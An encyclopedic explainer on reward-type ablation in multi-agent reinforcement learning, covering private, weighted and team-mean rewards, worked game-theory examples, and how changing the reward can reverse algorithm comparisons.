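# Reward-type ablation: testing multi-agent learning results by changing the reward

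## What a reward-type ablation is

A reward-type ablation is an experiment in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers train the same algorithms in the same environment several times, changing only the reward function, which is the rule that turns the agents' results into the numbers they learn from. If algorithm A beats algorithm B when each agent learns from its own results but loses when all the agents share a team reward, then the finding that A is better than B depends on the type of reward.

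*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) reports a case of this kind in one of its environments, a simulation of Apple's App Store with three agents. It compares algorithms whose agents learn separately with algorithms whose agents pool their information during training. When each agent's reward was its own payoff, the best separate learner performed better than the best pooled method. When the reward also included the other agents' payoffs, the order reversed. The simulated store was the same under both rewards, though the best algorithm in each family may not have been.

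### Several agents learning at once

A reinforcement-learning agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. With one agent, the environment usually stays the same, so an action has the same range of consequences throughout training. With several agents, the value of an action also depends on what the others do, which changes as their policies are adjusted.

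The usual mathematical description is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and every agent's action. It also gives each agent a numerical reward after each joint action. In a foraging game on a grid, for instance, the state records where the agents and food are, the actions are moving and trying to pick up food, and a food item disappears once agents strong enough to lift it have picked it up.

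A reward-type ablation distinguishes an agent's payoff from its reward, though textbooks mostly call both the reward. The *payoff*, written π_i for agent i, is what the environment gives the agent for a joint action. (Many papers use π for the policy; here it always means a payoff.) The *reward*, written R_i, is the number that the learning algorithm tries to maximise. The two can be equal, or the experimenter can choose a rule that computes the reward from the payoffs. Pant and Yu built their software in two layers for this purpose. The environment computes every agent's payoff, and a separate layer computes each agent's reward from those payoffs. Each version of the reward, with everything else held fixed, is a *reward arm*, like an arm of a clinical trial.

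Games also differ in how far the agents' interests agree. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, and in a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. Mixed-motive games lie in between. For example, suppose three agents have six coins each and can put any number of them into a common pot, which the game doubles and splits equally. Each coin in the pot returns two coins to the group but only two-thirds of a coin to the agent who gave it, so each agent ends up with more by keeping its coins, whatever the others do. Yet all three end up with twelve coins if everyone gives everything, and with only six if no one gives anything.

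This classification depends on what the agents are trying to maximise, so changing the reward can turn one kind of game into another. Atrazhev (2023), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Energy Coordination in Demand Response Methods*, makes this point about level-based foraging, a standard version of the grid game in which agents and food have levels of strength. With a joint reward, the task is cooperative. With individual rewards, a high-level agent can take food without waiting for its partners, and Atrazhev classes the result as a tragedy of the commons. In game-theoretic terms, the arms of a reward-type ablation are therefore different games, even though they share an environment in the limited sense of having the same states, actions, transitions and payoffs.

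### Independent learning, centralised training and seeds

In *independent learning*, each agent learns from its own observations and reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022), a review, credits this approach with scaling to larger teams, since nobody has to gather all the agents' information in one place. The drawback is that each agent's environment keeps changing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem as long as the other agents' policies are frozen, but not once those agents start learning.

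At the other extreme, one controller could choose everybody's actions. With five agents and ten actions each, it would have to choose among 100,000 joint actions at every step, and it would need all five agents' observations even after training. *Centralised training*, short for centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), is a compromise. During training, some component sees all the agents' information, often a critic, which is a network that estimates future reward. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. Of the sixteen learning algorithms in Coopetition-Gym, seven are independent and nine use centralised training. These are the two families that changed places in the App Store.

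Results depend partly on chance, because a network starts from random values and the agents explore by taking random actions. A *seed* is the number that fixes this randomness, so two runs with the same seed should give the same result, while runs with different seeds can give quite different ones. Runs with different seeds are the independent repetitions of the experiment. A single run per algorithm cannot show whether one algorithm is better or just luckier, and an ablation has to distinguish the two in every arm. This report uses the word *reversal* only when the sign of a comparison differs between arms and the statistics support both signs.

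### Three rewards from one set of payoffs

Pant and Yu use three rewards, which cover most of what other researchers have tried as well. Under the *private reward* an agent learns from its own payoff:

R_i = π_i

Under the *weighted reward*, which Pant and Yu call "integrated", the agent's own payoff counts in full and the other agents' payoffs count in part:

R_i = π_i + Σ D_ij π_j, summed over every other agent j

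The number D_ij is the *interdependence weight*, the weight that agent i's reward puts on agent j's payoff. In Coopetition-Gym it runs from 0 to 1. Under the *team-mean reward*, "cooperative" in Pant and Yu's terms, all n agents receive the average payoff of the group:

R_i = (1/n) Σ π_j, summed over all agents, i included

The coin game can illustrate these rewards. Suppose agent 1 puts in nothing, agent 2 three coins and agent 3 all six. The pot doubles from nine coins to eighteen, and each agent takes out six and adds whatever it held back, so the payoffs are 12, 9 and 6. For the weighted reward, let agent 1 depend little on the others (D_12 = D_13 = 0.1), agent 2 depend on both equally (D_21 = D_23 = 0.5) and agent 3 depend mostly on agent 1 (D_31 = 0.8, D_32 = 0.2). Agent 3's reward is then 6 + 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 9 = 17.4.

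| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins put in | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Private reward (equal to the payoff) | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Weighted reward | 13.5 | 18 | 17.4 |
| Team-mean reward | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The agent that gave nothing has the highest private reward and the lowest weighted reward, and the team mean does not show this difference. The weighted rewards also add up to far more than the payoffs, so a score of 18 in one arm and 9 in another does not mean that the agents did twice as well in the first.

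The weighted reward includes the rewards of the other two arms as special cases, apart from a difference in scale for the team mean. When every weight is zero, it is the private reward. When every weight is one, each agent receives the sum of all payoffs, 27 in the example, which is the team mean multiplied by the number of agents.

The weights need not be symmetric. The Coopetition-Gym documentation derives agent i's weight on agent j from how much i depends on j. For each of i's goals, this takes into account how much the goal matters, whether i needs j to reach it, and how hard j would be to replace. For example, revenue might make up 0.8 of a firm's goals and reputation 0.2. If the firm needs one irreplaceable platform for all its revenue and none of its reputation, its weight on the platform is 0.8. The platform's weight on the firm may be close to zero. For a joint venture between Samsung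 and Sony to make LCD panels, Pant and Yu set Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff at 0.86 and Samsung's on Sony's at 0.64, because Sony relied on Samsung's factories more than Samsung relied on Sony.

Pant and Yu sort their environments into four *mechanism classes*, families whose payoffs work in the same way. The formula above gives the full weighted reward only in the interdependence class. In the trust, collective action and reciprocity classes, the weighted reward has an extra term, M_i, which depends on the history of play. For example, an agent that has contributed steadily to its team receives a loyalty bonus. In those three classes, a difference between the private arm and the weighted arm could come from the other agents' payoffs or from M_i.

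### Ablation and reward shaping

In machine learning, an ablation normally removes or alters part of an algorithm to find out what it contributes. For example, a researcher might disable the memory an algorithm uses to replay past experience, retrain it, and measure how far performance falls. Pant and Yu also ran an experiment of this kind. Three related algorithms kept breaking down in one environment, so Pant and Yu looked for the cause by retraining them with three different learning rates for the critic, which control the size of its updates.

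A reward-type ablation changes the reward that an algorithm maximises but leaves the algorithm itself unchanged. The word "ablation" is a little loose here, since the team-mean arm removes nothing. It fits best when an experimenter sets the weights on other agents' payoffs to zero, which removes those payoffs from the reward. Removing a component of the algorithm supports different conclusions. It can explain why the algorithm does well under a given reward, but it cannot show whether the algorithm would do well under another.

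Reward shaping also involves trying several rewards, and is easier to confuse with reward-type ablation, but its purpose is to find a reward that works. *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (2019) describes a typical case. Rewards for goals alone came too rarely for the agents to learn from, so the researchers tried richer ones, including a version that gave +1 for scoring, −1 for conceding, +0.8 for winning the ball and −0.8 for losing it. Researchers who are shaping a reward can keep the one that produces good play and discard the rest. In an ablation, they treat no reward as the right one. They choose the rewards beforehand, run every algorithm with each of them and report all the results, including those where their favoured algorithm does badly. This guards against searching for a reward under which one's own algorithm wins and publishing only that result, which would be a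 kind of shaping.

### From Pong to Coopetition-Gym

Researchers were changing rewards in this way well before the method had a name. An early and clear example with deep learning comes from Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*. They trained two agents to play the video game Pong, each controlling one paddle. Each agent was an independent deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates from the screen image how much future reward each action will bring. The agent that let the ball past always received −1. The researchers varied only the reward for scoring, from +1, which makes the game zero-sum, down to −1, which punishes both players whenever the ball goes out. They also rescaled the rewards so that the training signal was equally strong in every scheme, because otherwise a change in play might have come from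 the size of the rewards rather than the incentives.

Competitive agents served quickly and hit angled shots that bounced off the walls, while cooperative agents passed the ball straight across. In some rallies, both cooperative agents moved to the top edge of the screen and kept the ball in play indefinitely. They also stopped serving, because putting the ball in play could only lose them reward, and the game resumed only when a random exploratory action restarted it.

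Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) measured this in a preprint of the same title, which does not mention rescaling. The paddles hit the ball about 7 times per point under the competitive reward and about 655 times under the cooperative one. Wall bounces per hit fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Rallies stayed between 4 and 8 hits as the reward for scoring fell from +1 to −0.5, then jumped to about 410 at −0.75. An experimenter who had tried only the settings from +1 to −0.5 would have concluded that the reward hardly affects rally length.

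The experiment supports only limited conclusions about algorithms. Each average comes from ten games between the same pair of trained networks, so the spread around it (±543 hits in the cooperative case) reflects variation between games, not between training runs. The experiment also used only one learning algorithm, so it could show that behaviour depends on the reward, but not whether changing the reward would change which algorithm performs best.

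*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) came closer to the method described here. It tested several algorithms, both independent and multi-agent, in Space Invaders, running each once with individual rewards and once with team rewards. It did not give the procedure a special name.

Pant and Yu named their method reward-type ablation in May 2026. They study "coopetition", a term from management research for firms that cooperate to create value and compete over how to divide it. Their benchmark, Coopetition-Gym, has twenty environments, each with a switch for the three rewards, and they trained sixteen algorithms on it with seven seeds per configuration. They describe the separation of payoff from reward as new among multi-agent benchmarks. That may be fair for benchmark design, but the Pong and Space Invaders experiments had already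 changed the reward and kept the game. Pant and Yu added the name, the built-in switch and a much larger scale.

A reward-type ablation tests whether a published comparison of learning methods still holds when the reward changes. Most comparisons have never been tested this way, because a benchmark normally comes with one reward and everyone uses it. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that a simple independent learner could match or beat leading centralised methods at commanding units in the strategy game StarCraft. The result surprised researchers in a field that had put much of its effort into centralised training, and people still cite it. But all the units in that benchmark share a team reward, so the experiment cannot show whether the independent learner would do as well against centralised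 methods if each unit learned from its own results.

Developers of language-model agents now face the same choice of reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that trains every agent on one collective reward, without estimating each agent's contribution. Other groups estimate those contributions or train only the planning agent. Two such systems may differ in both algorithm and reward, and their scores alone will not show whether the algorithm or the reward caused a difference in performance.

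## How a change of reward can reverse a comparison

A new reward can change which algorithm wins in three ways. It can change the game, so that different actions become the best ones. It can keep the same best actions but add noise that makes their effects harder to detect, which slows some algorithms more than others. Or it can change only the size of the rewards, which matters because algorithms have internal settings that suit rewards of a certain size. All three can produce the same table of scores, but only the first changes the agents' incentives.

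### A different game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. With a weight of D on the other player's payoff, a player's rewards are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3D | 5D |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + D |

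Cooperation is the better response to a cooperator when 3 + 3D > 5, that is, when D > 2/3, and to a defector when 5D > 1 + D, that is, when D > 1/4. So defection is better whatever the other player does when D is below 1/4, and cooperation is better whatever the other player does when D is above 2/3. Between these thresholds, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. The game then has two Nash equilibria (outcomes in which neither player can gain by changing only its own action) where one player cooperates and the other defects. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise, cooperating with probability (4D − 1)/(D + 1).

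Suppose two algorithms each play this game for many rounds against a copy of themselves. One ignores the past and learns the best action for a single round. The other has a built-in form of reciprocity called tit-for-tat, so it cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Both take the wrong action by accident 1% of the time, as exploring agents do.

When D is below 1/4, the agents that ignore the past learn to defect, and their average payoff is about 1.03 per round. Tit-for-tat does better, even though one accidental defection sets off alternating retaliation that lasts until another accident interrupts it. In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, so its average payoff is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25. When D is above 2/3, the agents that ignore the past learn to cooperate and get about 2.99. Tit-for-tat still gets 2.25, because it keeps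 retaliating for accidents in a game where nobody has a reason to defect. The ranking by payoff has reversed, although neither algorithm has become better or worse at learning.

The value of D at which the ranking changes depends on how the agents that ignore the past behave in the middle range. If they settle on a lopsided outcome, they average about 2.5 and overtake tit-for-tat as soon as D passes 1/4. If they randomise, they overtake it only at about 3/7. A more flexible reciprocating agent might learn to forgive accidents when D is high. It would then match the simpler algorithm instead of losing to it, so in an ablation its advantage would disappear rather than reverse.

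The thresholds vary from game to game. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) calculates how much of the group's total payoff must be added to each player's own payoff before a social optimum (an outcome with the highest possible total) becomes an equilibrium. Adding s times the total has the same effect on incentives as putting a weight of D = s/(1 + s) on every other player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the required s is 2, which again gives the upper threshold of 2/3.

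For a public goods game in which n players contribute to a pot that grows by a factor c, Apt and Schäfer found that s is (1 − c/n)/(c − 1). In the three-agent coin game of the previous section, where the pot doubles, s is 1/3 and the weight needed is 1/4. With ten agents and the same doubling, s is 4/5 and the weight needed is 4/9. A weight of 0.3 would therefore make full contribution the best choice in the small group, but the large group would still face the dilemma. The same weight can have different effects in two environments merely because one has more agents.

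Apt and Schäfer proved that no finite fraction is enough to make the optimum an equilibrium in the tragedy of the commons or in Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. In both games, the optimum is an equilibrium only at an equal weight of 1, which is a full team reward.

The weights compound if the experimenter builds each agent's reward from the other agents' *rewards* instead of their payoffs, because those rewards already contain shares of everyone else's. In a team of 20, a nominal weight of 4% then acts like a weight of about 14%. *Contracts with Interdependent Preferences* (Weretka and Ray, 2026) derives the formula for this, in the context of pay for workers who care about one another's welfare.

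### A noisier signal

A team reward can also worsen an algorithm's performance even when it doesn't change any agent's incentives. If n agents work on separate tasks, so that no agent's action affects another's payoff, each agent can raise the team's average only by raising its own payoff. The same actions are therefore best under the private reward and the team-mean reward.

Suppose an agent is comparing two actions at one point in an episode, and the better action raises its payoff by 1 on average. The payoff varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 2, partly by chance and partly because agents explore elsewhere in the episode. Under the private reward, the agent needs about 32 episodes with each action before the gap between their average payoffs is twice its standard error.

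With 100 agents and a team-mean reward, the same choice changes the reward by only 1/100. The noise also shrinks, because independent variations partly cancel, but only to 2/√100 = 0.2. The effect is now a twentieth of the noise instead of half. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of that ratio, so the agent needs 3,200 episodes with each action instead of 32. In general, averaging over n agents divides an agent's own effect by n and the noise by √n, so the agent needs n times as many samples.

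Giving every agent the sum instead of the mean does not help, because it increases the effect and the noise equally. The weighted reward lies in between. With a weight of D on every other agent, the number of samples needed grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)D². At D = 0.5 this is nearly 26 for 100 agents but only 1.5 for three, so noise of this kind rarely explains a large difference in small groups.

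In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng proved that the problem extends beyond naive algorithms. In their example, each of n agents has one action that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. Any algorithm that learns only from the average reward needs at least (0.32n − 1.39)/ln(n + 1) trials to do well in the hardest version of this problem. An average of n zeros and ones can take only n + 1 values, so each trial gives little information about which action is better for each agent. With 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, the bound is about 2,800 days. (Bagnell and Ng leave out the constant and the logarithm and give a figure on the order of 100,000.) If the algorithm sees each agent's own reward, the number of trials can grow as slowly as the logarithm of n, provided that the agents explore well and each one influences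 only a few neighbours.

This noise slows independent learners most, because they cannot tell why the team's reward changed. A centralised critic observes every agent's actions, so it can learn to predict their effects and subtract them, but it cannot remove the variance due to chance. Suppose exploration causes three-quarters of the variance in the 100-agent example and chance causes the rest. An accurate critic then cuts the 3,200 episodes per action to 800. If the critic itself takes 300 episodes to train, the independent learner is faster under the private reward, with 64 episodes in all against more than 300. Under the team mean, the centralised method is faster, with 1,900 against 6,400. Changing the reward therefore reverses which method learns faster, although the best actions are the same under both rewards.

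Real critics are not perfectly accurate. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) argues that the difficulty affects policy-gradient methods in general, which adjust a policy directly in the direction that seems to raise reward. Its examples include MADDPG, a well-known method with centralised critics. The noise enters these methods through the estimated advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average one. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise derives a variance that grows about linearly with the number of agents. How much centralised training reduces the disadvantage of a team reward therefore depends on the quality of the critic, and a badly trained critic may not reduce it at all.

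### Alignment and learnability

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, working at NASA around 2000, named the two properties that these examples separate. A reward is *aligned* (or "factored") with the group's goal if any change of action that raises an agent's own reward also raises the group's result. Its *learnability* is how strongly it depends on the agent's own actions compared with everyone else's. A team reward is aligned by construction, but its learnability falls as the group grows. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* compares team rewards to stock options, which work better in small companies because an employee of a large one can hardly see any effect of their own work on the share price.

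The private reward is usually easy to learn from, but it may not be aligned with the total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defection raises a player's own payoff and lowers the total. When agents have separate tasks, the private reward is both aligned and easy to learn from, so sharing rewards gains nothing.

Wolpert and Tumer's remedy for large groups is a *difference reward*, which is the group's result minus what the result would have been if the agent had taken some fixed default action. The subtraction removes much of the noise that other agents add to the learning signal. It does not change the agent's incentives, because the subtracted part does not depend on what the agent does. Garrido-Merchán gives a short proof that replacing a team reward with a difference reward keeps the same equilibria in non-random actions, and that the same changes of action count as improvements.

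Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, tested different rewards on a bin-packing problem in which each of 20 agents chooses a bin for one item and the group tries to fill as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, the agents averaged 3.3 with a difference reward and 7.8 with a team reward, where lower is better. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, scored 6.0. The agents therefore beat annealing with the difference reward and lost to it with the team reward, though both rewards were aligned with the same goal. The loss is weaker evidence than the win, because Wolpert and colleagues attributed it to the extra tuning that annealing had received.

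Learnability can matter more than alignment. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, tested systems of 50 agents and found that some slightly misaligned rewards with little noise consistently served the group's goal better than their aligned counterparts. So it is not necessarily a mistake when agents with a private reward achieve a better team result than agents with a team reward. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) describes the same dilemma in current methods: a global reward favours cooperation but adds variance with every agent, while local rewards allow faster learning but can lead to poor coordination.

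### A different scale

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant can change what an algorithm learns, even though it changes neither the best actions nor the ratio of signal to noise. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random, so that agents continue to explore. If the bonus has a coefficient of τ and two actions differ in reward by Δ, the policy that maximises the sum of reward and bonus is e^(Δ/τ) times as likely to choose the better action as the worse one.

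In an example with three agents that have separate tasks, the better of two actions is worth 1 more than the other under the private reward, and the coefficient is 0.5. Each agent then picks the better action 88% of the time (odds of about 7.4 to 1). The team mean shrinks the difference to 1/3, which lowers this to 66% (odds of 1.9 to 1). A second algorithm takes the action with the higher estimated value but acts at random in 30% of cases. Once its estimates are good, it picks the better action 85% of the time whatever the scale of the reward, so it does slightly worse than the first algorithm in the private arm and much better in the team-mean arm. Dividing the coefficient by three in the team-mean arm would restore the original order.

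Learning rates can have a similar effect. In plain gradient ascent, tripling the rewards triples every update, just as tripling the learning rate would. Many modern optimisers divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, which removes most of this effect. But a critic usually learns by minimising a squared error, which grows ninefold when rewards triple, so if the critic and the policy share a network, the critic has more influence on the shared weights. Pant and Yu report that some algorithms with deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, broke down numerically under some reward types but not others.

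Clipping, which cuts off values beyond a limit, can do more damage. In the coin game, the private rewards were 12, 9 and 6, and the weighted rewards were 13.5, 18 and 17.4. Clipping at 10 would change the private rewards to 10, 9 and 6, which still differ, but it would change every weighted reward to 10. The agents would then in effect be playing a different game, without the differences that the weights were meant to create.

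Rescaling is therefore a sensible precaution, and Tampuu and colleagues did it in their Pong experiment. But it cannot make two arms alike in every respect, so the experimenter has to choose what to match. With 100 agents on separate tasks, multiplying the team mean by 100 restores the effect of an agent's own action to its size under the private reward, but makes the noise ten times as large as it was there. Multiplying by 10 restores the noise but leaves the effect at a tenth of its size.

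In an experiment in Wolpert and Tumer, *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, sixty agents repeatedly chose which nights to visit a bar that was unpleasant when too empty or too crowded. The best temperature, which controls how randomly the agents choose, was between 0.01 and 0.02 for the difference rewards and between 0.1 and 0.2 for the team reward. An agent's choice changes both kinds of reward by the same amount, so the tenfold gap presumably comes from the greater noise in the team reward. Testing both kinds of reward at the same temperature would have put one of them at a disadvantage. But the team reward did worse in all six versions of the problem even at its best temperature, so poor settings don't fully explain its worse results.

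### The direction depends on the kind of game

Giving enough weight to the other player's payoff leads selfish learners to the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in all games. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, studied players who minimise a mixture of their own cost and the total cost, with a share α for the total. When the total is the sum of the players' costs, this is the weighted reward with weight α on everyone else.

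They measured the damage by the *price of anarchy*, the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal. The total counts only actual costs, so the measure stays the same as the players become more altruistic. For games in which players maximise payoffs, the ratio is the other way up, and a higher value is again worse. These are the worst values that any game in each class can reach:

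| Class of game | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing, three players | 3 | 6 | unlimited |
| Linear congestion | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Valid utility | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One-road congestion, definite choices only | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

In a cost-sharing game, players choose facilities and split the cost of each one equally among its users. The price of anarchy for n players is n/(1 − α), where α is the weight each player gives to the others' costs, so altruism makes the worst case worse. Suppose three players all use a facility that costs 6, although another that would serve them equally well costs 1. Each pays 2. A selfish player would switch and pay 1 alone, leaving the other two to split the 6. With α = 1/2, a player counts staying as a cost of 2 + ½ × 4 = 4 and switching as a cost of 1 + ½ × 6 = 4, so nobody has a reason to switch and the group stays with the expensive facility.

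In linear congestion games, players choose routes, and the delay on each road rises linearly with the number of users. The worst case, (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), again rises with altruism, but only from 2.5 to 3. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the same reluctance to make changes that affect many other players.

Valid utility games include problems such as choosing sites for facilities, where each new site adds less as coverage grows. Altruism does not change the worst case in these games. In Chen and colleagues' example, one player covers site 1 or site 2, and the other covers site 1 or nothing. If the first player covers site 1 and the second covers nothing, they cover one site in total. The total rises only if both move, so no amount of weight on it gives either player a reason to move first.

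If every player chooses one road from the same list, however, the price of anarchy is 4/(3 + α), which falls to 1 as the players become fully altruistic. This holds only when players settle on definite choices. If ten players each pick one of ten identical roads at random, the expected total cost is 19, compared with a minimum of 10, and this random play remains an equilibrium at every level of altruism. An algorithm that settles on one action may therefore benefit from a higher altruism weight when one that keeps randomising does not.

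These results are about equilibria, which learning agents may never reach. Chen and colleagues' bounds for the first three classes also cover the long-run average of *no-regret* learners, which do at least as well over time as they would have done with any single fixed action. However, deep reinforcement-learning algorithms are not guaranteed to be no-regret learners. The bounds also describe the worst game in each class, and outcomes in an ordinary game may be much better.

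When comparing algorithms, the best equilibrium matters as well as the worst. Chen and colleagues proved that their upper limit on the best equilibrium's cost falls as altruism rises, in both cost-sharing and linear congestion games. With three players sharing costs, this limit falls from 1.83 times the optimum to exactly the optimum, while the worst case grows without limit. In such games, a high weight can therefore make it more important whether an algorithm finds the good equilibrium or gets stuck in a bad one. In the one-road game, a high weight brings all the definite equilibria closer to the optimum, so it matters less which one an algorithm finds. The same change of reward can widen the gap between two algorithms in one class of game and narrow it in another, and averaging over both could hide the two effects.

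### What each route predicts

If the game has changed, training leads the agents to different behaviour, so the difference between arms should persist with longer training and better tuning. It should also appear at weights predicted from the payoffs, such as 1/4 and 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma. Starting the agents from policies learned in another arm is a more direct test. Two agents that ignore the past and begin by always cooperating should gradually switch to defecting at D = 0.1 but keep cooperating at D = 0.8.

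Noise alone gives agents no reason to leave a good policy once they have found it. If noise causes the gap, the gap should shrink when each update averages over more episodes and grow when the experimenter adds agents. With separate tasks, about n times as many episodes should be enough to close it for an independent learner. Replacing the team reward with a difference reward should also remove much of the gap, but a gap caused by a change of game would remain, because the difference reward keeps the team reward's incentives.

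If scale is the cause, the experimenter should be able to reproduce the reversal without sharing any payoffs. In the example with the entropy bonus, dividing the private reward by three lowers the agent's rate of choosing the better action from 88% to 66%, as the team mean did. A smaller bonus would raise that rate, but more episodes would not, because the best policy for that combination of reward and bonus chooses the better action 66% of the time.

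Raising D from 0 to 1 can change the game, the noise and the scale together, so an experimenter may see several of these patterns at once and will need controls to separate them. If larger batches narrow a gap, and neither rescaling nor retuning removes the rest, the remaining gap is most likely due to a change of game.

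## Choosing the reward arms and holding the rest fixed

An ablation tests a comparison, so the first step is to write that comparison as a difference with a sign. For example, "In this environment, with private rewards, algorithm A earns the group a higher average payoff than algorithm B" means that the payoff difference A − B is positive, so an experimenter can look for an arm in which it is negative. "Independent learning works well in social dilemmas" cannot reverse in this way because it does not compare independent learning with another method.

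The wording of the claim also determines which arms test it. If researchers claim only that A is better at teamwork, a reversal under private rewards limits how far their result extends but does not contradict it. If they claim that A is the better multi-agent algorithm in general, the claim covers both private and team-mean rewards, and a reversal between them refutes it.

### Separating payoffs from rewards

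The code should keep payoffs and rewards in separate layers, as Coopetition-Gym does, and log both. Nothing else that the agents observe should depend on the arm. In Pant and Yu's environments, however, each agent observes its own interdependence weights by default, so raising the weights changes the agent's observations as well as its reward. A setting can hide the weights, but Pant and Yu left them visible in their study.

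The weights can also enter the reward twice. In the reciprocity class, they affect both how much of a partner's payoff the agent receives and how strongly the history-dependent term M_i responds to the partner's recent behaviour. Four arms can separate these effects: the agent's own payoff alone, its own payoff plus M_i, its own payoff plus the others' weighted payoffs, and all three together. If A and B change places when only M_i is added to the agent's own payoff, the reversal does not require payoff sharing.

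### The two ends and the steps between them

Most ablations need the private reward and the team-mean reward. An ablation also needs a graded series of weights between the two if it is to show where a reversal happens, or whether A leads at both ends but loses in the middle.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, give a convenient formula for one. Each agent keeps a share s of its own payoff and divides the rest equally among the others:

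R_i = s π_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ π_j, summed over every other agent j

This formula gives the private reward when s = 1 and the team mean when s = 1/n. For values of s in between, it creates the same incentives as a weighted reward with D = (1 − s)/(s(n − 1)), but the rewards always add up to the total payoff. When the payoffs in the coin game are 12, 9 and 6, setting s = 0.5 (which makes D = 0.5) gives rewards of 9.75, 9 and 8.25, which add up to 27. The ordinary weighted reward would double the total to 54. However, the formula does not keep everything constant, because when agents have separate tasks, an agent's action affects its reward only s times as much as it would under the private reward.

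The series should have the most steps near the weight at which the best actions change. For a game with known payoffs, a rule for finding this weight follows from Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level. When the group is at its best outcome, an agent that could gain by changing its action no longer benefits once D exceeds its gain divided by the others' combined loss. In the coin game, for example, an agent that keeps a coin gains 1/3 and the others lose 4/3, which gives the threshold of 1/4 from the previous section. Apt and Schäfer proved that multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the threshold.

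Above this threshold, the group's best outcome is an equilibrium, but there may be worse equilibria. Willis and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which cooperation must be the best choice whatever the others do. The two standards differ in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but either is better off hunting hares if the other does. Hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium at D = 0. Willis and colleagues find that, in their version, cooperation becomes the best choice whatever the other hunter does only when s falls below 2/3, which corresponds to D = 1/2. Between 0 and 1/2, two algorithms can settle on different equilibria of the same game, so the series should cover that whole range.

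It also matters whose payoffs receive the weight. In a three-player game that Willis and colleagues constructed, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives 3 to the next player in a circle. A weight of 1/3 on that neighbour's payoff is enough to remove the temptation to defect. Weight on the third player's payoff adds noise but no incentive to cooperate, because the cooperating player cannot affect that payoff.

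In a constant-sum game, a graded series doesn't change incentives until it reaches D = 1. If the payoffs always add up to K, the weighted reward equals (1 − D)π_i + DK, so raising D only shrinks the part that the agent can influence. At D = 1, and under the team mean, the reward is constant, so the agents have nothing to learn from. Any difference between algorithms in either arm would not reflect how well they learn.

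Most environments are too complicated for these calculations, but an experimenter can estimate the threshold by training agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, did this with independent learners in three games. They first trained the agents on private rewards, then lowered s in steps and continued training at each step. Their estimate, the *self-interest level*, is the largest s at which the group's total payoff is not significantly worse than the best they measured.

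In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if some remain nearby. The group's total was 208 at D = 0.2 and 295 at D = 1/3, then jumped to 540 at D = 0.4 and changed little at higher values. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the total rose more gradually, from 3,646 at D = 1/3 to 4,173 at 0.4 and 4,613 at 0.5. An ablation of Commons Harvest with arms at 0, 0.2 and 1/3 would have missed the large change between 1/3 and 0.4.

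These thresholds are only a guide, because they come from one learning algorithm, five seeds, and agents that had already learned to be selfish. When Willis and colleagues started instead from agents trained alone, the agents learned to cooperate at slightly lower weights, but more slowly. In both games, the best results came at the self-interest level rather than with a full team reward, which is another reason to include intermediate arms.

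The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones reward everyone. Sharing rewards did not improve the group's result, because eating green mushrooms, which makes more of them grow, was the better strategy even for a selfish agent. The agents learned this strategy only when Willis and colleagues added players gradually. In such a game, a difference between the private and team-mean arms would reflect how hard the strategy is to learn, not a conflict of interest between the agents.

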